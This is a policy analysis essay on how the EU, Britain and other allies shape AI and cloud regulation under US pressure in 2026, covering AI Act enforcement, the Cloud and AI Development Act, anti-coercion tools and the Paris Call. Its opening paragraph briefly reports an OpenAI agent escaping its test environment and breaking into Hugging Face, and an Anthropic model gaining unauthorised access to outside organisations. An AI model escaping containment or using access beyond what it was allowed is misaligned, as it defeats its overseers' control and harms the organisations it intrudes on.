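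In October the office turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent American developers. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

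Henna Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers test their models in environments the models cannot escape. This question concerns loss of control much more directly than anything in the high-risk rules.

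By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines under these rules. Four months is too short to draw conclusions, since the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. The Commission may also be able to wait out the current American administration. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. An investigation that began in 2026 could therefore lead to a fine well after Trump's term ends in January 2029. Developers would still have a reason to cooperate in the meantime, but a safety rule is less effective if the penalty comes years after the danger.

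The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could also fail for a purely legal reason. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing before release outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the EU may be unable to punish a developer whose model escapes during a test, even if the EU is willing to risk a dispute with Washington. European lawmakers wrote the exemption into the Act in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

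## European efforts to depend less on the United States

An ally under American pressure can concede or refuse, and it can also spend money so that the next threat does less damage. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a technology sovereignty package meant to make the EU less reliant on foreign chips, AI and cloud computing (computing power and software that customers use over a network).

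### How pressure can weaken its own channel

In the bargaining model, alternatives to American technology reduce *T*, the damage Washington can do. The government in the first example expected refusal to cost €6 billion and concession to cost €5 billion, so it conceded. If alternatives halved *T*, refusing would cost only €3 billion, so the government would refuse and save €2 billion. The more such threats it expects, the more it should spend on alternatives: up to €2 billion for one threat and up to €10 billion for five.

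US pressure also makes concessions unpopular in Europe, and it does so faster than Europe can reduce its dependence. A government can lose votes over a concession within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. DFRLab reports that participants in the Atlantic Council workshops identified three motives for digital sovereignty: protection against coercion, economic competitiveness, and a political response to lost trust, which has been the dominant motive since early 2026. The EU may therefore become less willing to concede well before it becomes less dependent, and until then American threats could do as much damage as before.

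### What the Commission proposed in June 2026

The European Commission's tech sovereignty package consists of two proposed laws (the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act), a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for AI in energy. In the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not "afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids.

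The cloud law's three main parts would speed up the construction of data centres, support European research on frontier AI, and set conditions for cloud companies that want to sell to public authorities. The law was still a proposal as of 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

Mario Draghi recommended such a law in his 2024 report on competitiveness, and the Commission started consulting on it that October, a month before Trump won the American election, so the idea did not begin as a response to him. Europe's weak position in the cloud market would have been a reason to act under any president. The package also came nine days before the June cut-off of Anthropic's models, so the cut-off did not prompt it. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* nevertheless credits the cut-off with giving the package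 an urgency that no policy paper could have created.

### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" by how well they resist foreign control. The table summarises the main conditions, most of which come from the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Main conditions | Could the European subsidiary of an American company qualify? |
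|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal base, equipment and customer data in the EU, unless the public body asks otherwise; the company assesses itself | Yes |
| 2 | An outside audit; staff and technical support in the EU; no use of the data to train foreign AI systems | Yes, if it can stop its parent company and the US government from reading data or disrupting the service |
| 3 | No foreign control; staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as an "associated" country |
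| 4 | No foreign control, without exceptions; effective control over all software | No |

Every public authority would have to buy cloud services of at least level 1. National governments would assess which of their activities matter to public order, and those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4. Henna Virkkunen expects levels 1 and 2 to cover most public services, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The figure Mondaq gives for level 4, about 1 percent of computing work, is an assumption.

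The United States would have to meet six conditions to become an associated country. One is that it has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The export controls of June 2026 were such a measure. Another is that it cannot compel a provider to interrupt its service. A third is a valid EU decision that American data protection is adequate. The United States has one, but DFRLab reports that the EU's data protection board has asked the Commission to check whether it remains valid given a Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to dismiss regulators.

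The criteria for the levels cover software but not hardware, which leaves a large gap. A European company could run a level 4 service entirely on Nvidia chips, which remain subject to American export law. The service would be safe from a sudden shutdown by an American cloud company but not from a refusal to sell it replacement chips. The Chips Act 2.0 addresses that problem separately and much more slowly.

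### Where to draw the lines

American companies and European campaigners have both attacked the proposal, for opposite reasons. The industry group CCIA objected on the day it came out, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). According to FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026), an association of large American technology companies called the proposal a "progressive market shutdown", while the news site Euractiv described the Commission as "keen to keep Americans on side".

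*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, is closer to Euractiv's view. It finds that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market to European suppliers. The details mostly support this. American subsidiaries could sell at the two levels that cover most public services. Public buyers would have to give credit for "European added value", but it is worth only 15 of the 120 points, so an American bid could lose all 15 and still win by being clearly better or cheaper.

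Level 3 gets the most attention because foreign ownership becomes a barrier there. Virkkunen said American companies would have difficulty reaching it because of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Level 2 could matter more in practice. An American subsidiary at that level must show that foreign access to customer data "is prevented", and an auditor will have to decide whether encryption and separate management are enough. Level 2 could exclude American companies from far more public work than levels 3 and 4 would if auditors are strict, or differ little from level 1 if they are lenient.

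France already requires its ministries to keep sensitive data with providers that are immune to foreign law, under a certification scheme called SecNumCloud. An attempt to include similar criteria in an EU-wide cloud certificate failed when governments could not agree, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Ownership rules also do not end dependence on US technology. Two French providers, S3NS and Bleu, rely on technology from Google and Microsoft respectively.

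Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants openness to trusted partners (*Cloud AI Development Act*). Some members of the European Parliament want more control over essential technologies (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). European telecoms companies oppose extending the compulsory levels to private operators of critical services (Telecompaper, *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*). They would have to pay for the switch, so sovereignty can be unpopular even with European companies.

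The Commission must review the criteria at least every 18 months and could change them without a new law. It could also add a country to the associated list or remove one. A US administration seeking a concession could therefore demand recognition at level 3, which the Commission could grant more quietly than it could amend the AI Act.

### Money, market share and building delays

European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies now hold more than 70 percent.

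The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which would require growth of about 17 to 25 percent a year. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), the target for investment in data centres is €200 billion by 2036. Another €120 billion would go to the chip industry, and €100 billion to cloud services, AI and "gigafactories" (very large data centres for AI). Open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years.

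Most of these figures are amounts the Commission hopes to attract from others. Even if all the money arrives, €200 billion over ten years is €20 billion a year. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year alone, mostly for its cloud business. Workshop participants complained to the Atlantic Council that some national commitments were orders of magnitude too small to build competitive infrastructure.

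The EU has also been slow to build. Von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories in February 2025. The Commission planned to invite formal bids by the end of that year but missed the date, and then postponed the cloud law several times. The law would limit the permit process to 12 months in special zones, but public opposition is another obstacle. *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026) reports that thousands of people marched in Dublin in November 2026 to demand a halt to large new data centres, and that others marched in Amsterdam, Paris and Zaragoza.

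Wade also accuses Ireland, which was chairing meetings of EU ministers, of steering the law in favour of American companies, even though the law is meant to make Europe less dependent on them. The article is an opinion piece, but Wade's concern has some basis in the proposal, because the faster permits do not depend on who owns a data centre. If Amazon and Microsoft build most of the new capacity, the EU could meet its target and still be as dependent as before.

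### The American reply

American critics argue that digital sovereignty is self-defeating. Europe needs a great deal of computing power to adopt AI, and American companies supply most of it. Critics say that excluding these companies would leave European hospitals and manufacturers with more expensive and weaker services, and that Europe would fall further behind and become more dependent. The State Department made part of this argument in a February 2026 cable opposing rules that keep data within a country.

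Some workshop participants similarly argued that applying ownership rules to ordinary cloud use would be costly and reduce capacity, and that European alternatives did not yet exist at a comparable scale. A right to change supplier is of little use without a good alternative. Open-source software does not make Europe self-sufficient either, since developers in the United States and India contribute a large share of it.

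This is a good argument against cutting Europe off from American technology, but the Commission has not proposed that. If Mondaq's figure is about right, the strictest level would affect about 1% of computing work. Paying more for that part is a form of insurance, which can be worthwhile even if the service is worse. How much is worth paying depends on the risk, and the workshop participants disagreed about that risk. Some pointed out that SWIFT, the banks' messaging system, had cut off individual countries without wrecking global finance, though that would not reassure a country that lost access.

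The critics have a stronger case about frontier models. A European government can move its files to a European cloud with some effort, but no European cloud can supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without Anthropic's permission. Sovereignty in frontier models requires either a European developer of similar ability or a model that nobody can withdraw.

### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models partly meet the second requirement. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released some of the strongest open-weight models. A French ministry that ran one on its own servers could keep using it if relations with Beijing or Washington broke down, but might not get the next version.

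Open models also make safety testing less dependent on developers, because evaluators can download the weights and test them without the developer's cooperation. But they can do so only after release, when it is too late to withdraw a model found to have dangerous abilities. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards. The AI Act applies to Chinese developers whose models are on the EU market, but fining a developer would not retrieve copies that users have already downloaded.

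European governments may not be ready to check such models. One workshop participant described a government that tried a foreign open-source model and found biases it had not expected. DFRLab does not name the country or the model.

The cloud law would treat Chinese cloud companies differently from Chinese models. Even at level 1, a foreign-owned provider must show that its home country does not require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Chinese law requires such early reporting, so this condition would probably exclude Chinese providers from all public contracts while admitting American ones. A European provider could still run a downloaded Chinese model at level 2 if it blocked any remote features that could disrupt the service. Level 4 would be much harder to meet because the provider would have to show that no foreign entity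 controls the development of its software. It is unclear how an auditor would apply that test to a model's weights.

### The anti-coercion instrument

Alternatives to American technology reduce the damage from losing it, but they don't protect the EU from a tariff on cars. The EU can respond to that kind of pressure with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a particular policy. Many of Trump's threats over digital rules seem to fit that definition.

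The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally for no more than four months.
2. EU governments decide whether there is coercion, normally within eight to ten weeks. At least 15 of the 27 must agree, and they must represent 65 percent of the EU's population.
3. The EU asks the other country to stop and tries to negotiate.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, subject to a further vote by member states' representatives.

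Besides tariffs, the EU could exclude American companies from public contracts, restrict their trade in services, limit their investments or suspend some of their intellectual property rights. These measures matter because American companies sell Europe many digital services, which tariffs on goods would not affect.

The EU did not use the instrument in any of the disputes over digital rules between August 2025 and October 2026. President Macron called for its use in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. The procedure is too slow for threats that last only days. Governments also disagree about the risk. Retaliation against American cloud companies would hurt their European customers and might provoke the cut-off that Europe fears. Ireland wants to protect those companies' headquarters there, and Poland wants American troops.

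The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument can deter US threats without being used. If Washington expects retaliation, it has more to lose by carrying out a threat, so *p* falls. But this works only if American officials believe that 15 governments would vote to use the instrument, and the EU gave them reason to doubt that when it accepted the Turnberry deal without starting the procedure.

### Partnership with Canada

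The EU is also looking for partners among other countries that depend on the United States. In June 2025 it signed a security and defence partnership with Canada, and the two sides agreed to work towards a digital trade agreement. In December they signed a memorandum on AI that provides for cooperation on research, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in industry and public services, but does not create duties for developers.

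The cloud law could give such a partnership commercial value. Canadian companies could sell at level 3 if the Commission recognised Canada as an associated country, and the EU already accepts Canada's data protection law for businesses. But only companies free of American control would benefit, so an Amazon data centre in Montreal would not qualify.

Workshop participants had mixed expectations of cooperation among middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Australia. One compared the likely result to Brexit's effect on finance, with some business moving at the margins but the United States still dominant. Another thought these countries could pool money and technology, as they do in joint weapons programmes. Pooling is more promising for frontier AI, because no middle power seems likely to match American spending alone, but it would take longer, since the partners would have to agree on who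 pays and who gets the computing power.

### Stronger safety rules or industrial policy

So far, Europe has reacted mainly with industrial policy. The cloud law would let the Commission name "frontier AI priority projects". The EU would have to give these projects at least as much computing time as member states do, as far as capacity allows. To qualify, a project must be pioneering, involve at least three member states and pool their computing resources. None of these criteria concerns safety. The Commission's description of the frontier AI challenge mentions advanced reasoning and "novel capabilities" but not safety, although its description of the robotics challenge does mention safety.

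The omission may be harmless, because the AI Act would still apply to a European model once it was on the market, even if other laws did not repeat its duties. But the EU would be funding a model that its own AI Office has to supervise. After putting public money and political support behind a European rival to OpenAI, the Commission would find it awkward to delay the launch over a failed safety test.

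Industrial policy could also change who lobbies against the safety rules. Nagrath cites a count in which 11 of the 12 developers that the rules probably cover are not European, so strict rules place little burden on European industry. If Europe had three or four frontier developers, several national governments would have a company to defend, as France defended Mistral in 2023.

Sovereignty could also make strict rules easier to keep. A government with a usable European model has less to fear if an American company withholds its own, so *T* is smaller. Washington would also find it harder to call the safety rules discriminatory if they applied to several European companies. Both benefits depend on European developers good enough to replace American ones, which the EU is unlikely to have for years, but the EU has an incentive to protect its developers as soon as it starts funding them.

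While the cloud law is still a draft, the European Parliament and member states could reduce that conflict by requiring developers to pass an independent safety evaluation before they receive publicly subsidized computing time. The evaluation would cost little compared with the computing, and the requirement would apply to European developers whatever happened to the AI Act.

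## Whether allies follow when Washington tightens its rules

Through 2025 Washington mostly pressed its allies to regulate technology less. In 2026 it began to control frontier models itself, which makes it possible to check whether American influence also leads allies to regulate more. If allies had held back to avoid being stricter than the United States, they should have become more willing to regulate once it tightened its rules. Britain, Canada and France did push for more control of AI in the second half of 2026. But Britain, the best documented case, mainly cited cyberattacks and warnings from AI companies as its reasons, and Washington was still asking other governments not to build new institutions for AI.

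### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump came close to signing a stronger order. The White House postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model before its release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the final version cut this to 30 days.

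Under Trump's AI order, a developer can offer the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal standards institute among the agencies that had 60 days to work out the details. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the classified benchmarks run by the NSA as part of the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The main aim is to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use AI to exploit them. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier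 Model Framework*, 2026).

None of this imposes a safety duty on AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach, but the order expressly says it does not require licensing or approval before release. The White House denied that it was overseeing models, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation (King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

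The order gave the EU and Britain little to copy. EU law had required developers to evaluate their most capable models since August 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute already had voluntary agreements to test American models before their release. The export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later were compulsory and much harsher, but they restricted allies and hardly gave them an example to follow.

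### A stricter debate without a stricter law

The American debate then went further than American policy. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

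Trump's own position shifted several times. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a federal task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. A month later he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

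Trump was also discussing guardrails with China. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, without saying which. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. Allies could infer that worrying about AI was now respectable in Washington, but they had no rule to adopt because the guardrails had not been written down.

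The United States, however, asked other governments to hold back on AI governance. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that before a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. Three weeks later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control the technology.

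These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the administration wanted to test American models for its own security but did not want other governments writing rules for them. An ally that copied this approach would have voluntary testing and no AI law, which is roughly what Britain already had.

### What allies did after June

Washington was not asking for stricter rules, so the first of the four checks for American influence cannot be met. The American example could still have mattered, and the dates and stated reasons give some indication of whether it did.

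| Date in 2026 | Ally | Measure | New duty on frontier developers? | Relation to US policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Canada | Bill on harmful content from chatbots | Not on severe risks | Eight days after the order, too soon to be a response |
| 2 August | EU | Power to fine developers of general-purpose models | No new duty, but the existing ones became enforceable | The EU had set the date in 2024 |
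| 22 September | Britain | Campaign for global standards through the G20 | No | Announced hours after Trump rejected a global scheme |
| October | Britain | Work on technical standards; amendment to a cyber security bill | Possibly, through the cyber law | Followed cyberattacks by AI agents |
| 9 November | France, Canada and others | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | No, the promises are voluntary | The US took part but did not sign |
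| 30 November | Britain | Proposal for a "Manchester Compact"; new cabinet committee | No | Prime minister cited his advisers, AI companies and cyberattacks |

South Korea's safety duties took effect in January, more than four months before Trump's order, so they cannot be a response to it. The EU sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after security incidents at those companies, not after a decision in Washington.

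### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham had been prime minister for about two months when he proposed a worldwide agreement on AI. Britain would chair the G20 in 2027, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was offering the country as an honest broker. He took the plan to the UN on 22 September. According to Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, he used the same speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, but gave no details. Two days later the press reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute. Burnham was seeking stricter international standards before Trump announced his task force or spoke favourably of guardrails, and while Washington was making it harder for Britain to test American models.

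On 30 November, Burnham gave a parliamentary committee his fullest explanation. The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The transcript, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), includes his statement that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed because development was accelerating without "the guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase".

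That borrowed word is the only trace of Trump's policy in the reasons Burnham gave. Burnham may have used it tactically, since a British plan in Trump's vocabulary is harder for Trump to reject. The companies' warnings are better evidence of American influence, but they came from American developers, not the US government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had made a similar point in October, telling a London audience that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from companies and their employees and was right to expect the government to take them seriously. Breese traces much of the public attention to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies had failed to act responsibly.

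The proposed compact rests on four guardrails, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

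Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories. A law requiring this would be a strong AI safety rule, but for now he has only offered the institute's help and asked companies to cooperate. Byrne asked how far they would cooperate, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Burnham wants G20 members to agree the compact in November 2027, and told the committee that common principles should come before further British legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) finds no timetable for an AI bill, although a parliamentary human rights committee had called for one in September. This sequence gives Washington considerable influence over British law, because the G20 normally works by consensus. If Britain waits for all its members,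 a US refusal would delay both the compact and the bill. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations among the obstacles, along with China's ambitions and disagreements within the British government. Burnham did concede that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, without waiting for a consensus, President Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and executives, mostly by video. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), six countries and ten companies signed the resulting declaration. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, all NATO members except Bahrain. Bessent took part for the United States, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

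The number of signatories is uncertain. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and leaves out one of the ten companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration was open to new signatories, which could explain the additions but not the missing company. The British account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention signing anything. If Britain did sign, it broke with Washington 21 months after both countries refused to sign an earlier French AI declaration in Paris.

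The declaration is fairly specific about severe risks. Governments and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

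The declaration's weak point is outside testing, which developers will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets some evaluators in could sign this without changing anything. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. So far that criticism seems fair, and it applies to the governments as well as the companies.

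The text is more useful as evidence about American influence. It lists the earlier efforts it builds on, including a G7 process begun in Hiroshima, voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting in September. The list omits Trump's June order but includes the G7 meeting at Evian, where leaders discussed access to frontier models days after Washington cut it off. The American action that influenced the declaration was therefore one that alarmed allies rather than one they wanted to copy.

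Canada's signature did not visibly damage its trade talks with the United States. Signing also carried little risk, since it placed no legal duty on any American company.

### Why loosening and tightening spread differently

The United States may impose tariffs on an ally that keeps a strict digital rule, but it has not punished any ally for lacking an AI safety rule. In the bargaining model, *p* × *T* therefore doesn't push allies towards stricter policy, and any effect has to come through *V*, the value the ally's own government puts on the rule.

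Competition can raise *V* as well as lower it. In the earlier example of a rule on hiring software, the fear of losing €2.5 billion in investment cut *V* from €2 billion to −€0.5 billion. If the United States restored a similar rule, that fear would fade and the European rule would be worth having again. A voluntary American scheme would do much less. If it removed a tenth of the fear, *V* would rise only to −€0.25 billion, and the government would still do nothing. A binding American testing duty might therefore move allies much more than the June order did.

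Looser and stricter rules also differ in how much business support they have. European companies wanted the high-risk rules postponed, so American pressure for a delay had support inside Europe. Stricter rules for frontier models usually lack such support. They briefly had some in the autumn of 2026, because the heads of the largest American developers were calling for a slowdown, and Burnham's account suggests that he listened to them.

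Washington's remaining influence on allies' rules comes from its example, shared information and the habits of developers. A company that has prepared a model for review by the US government can offer the same tests to a British evaluator with little extra work. Britain and Japan could also learn from what American reviewers find. But the NSA's benchmarks are classified, so an ally can copy the idea of a review without knowing what the reviewers measure. The White House's request in September also showed that Washington can tighten its own control of frontier models by making allied evaluators wait.
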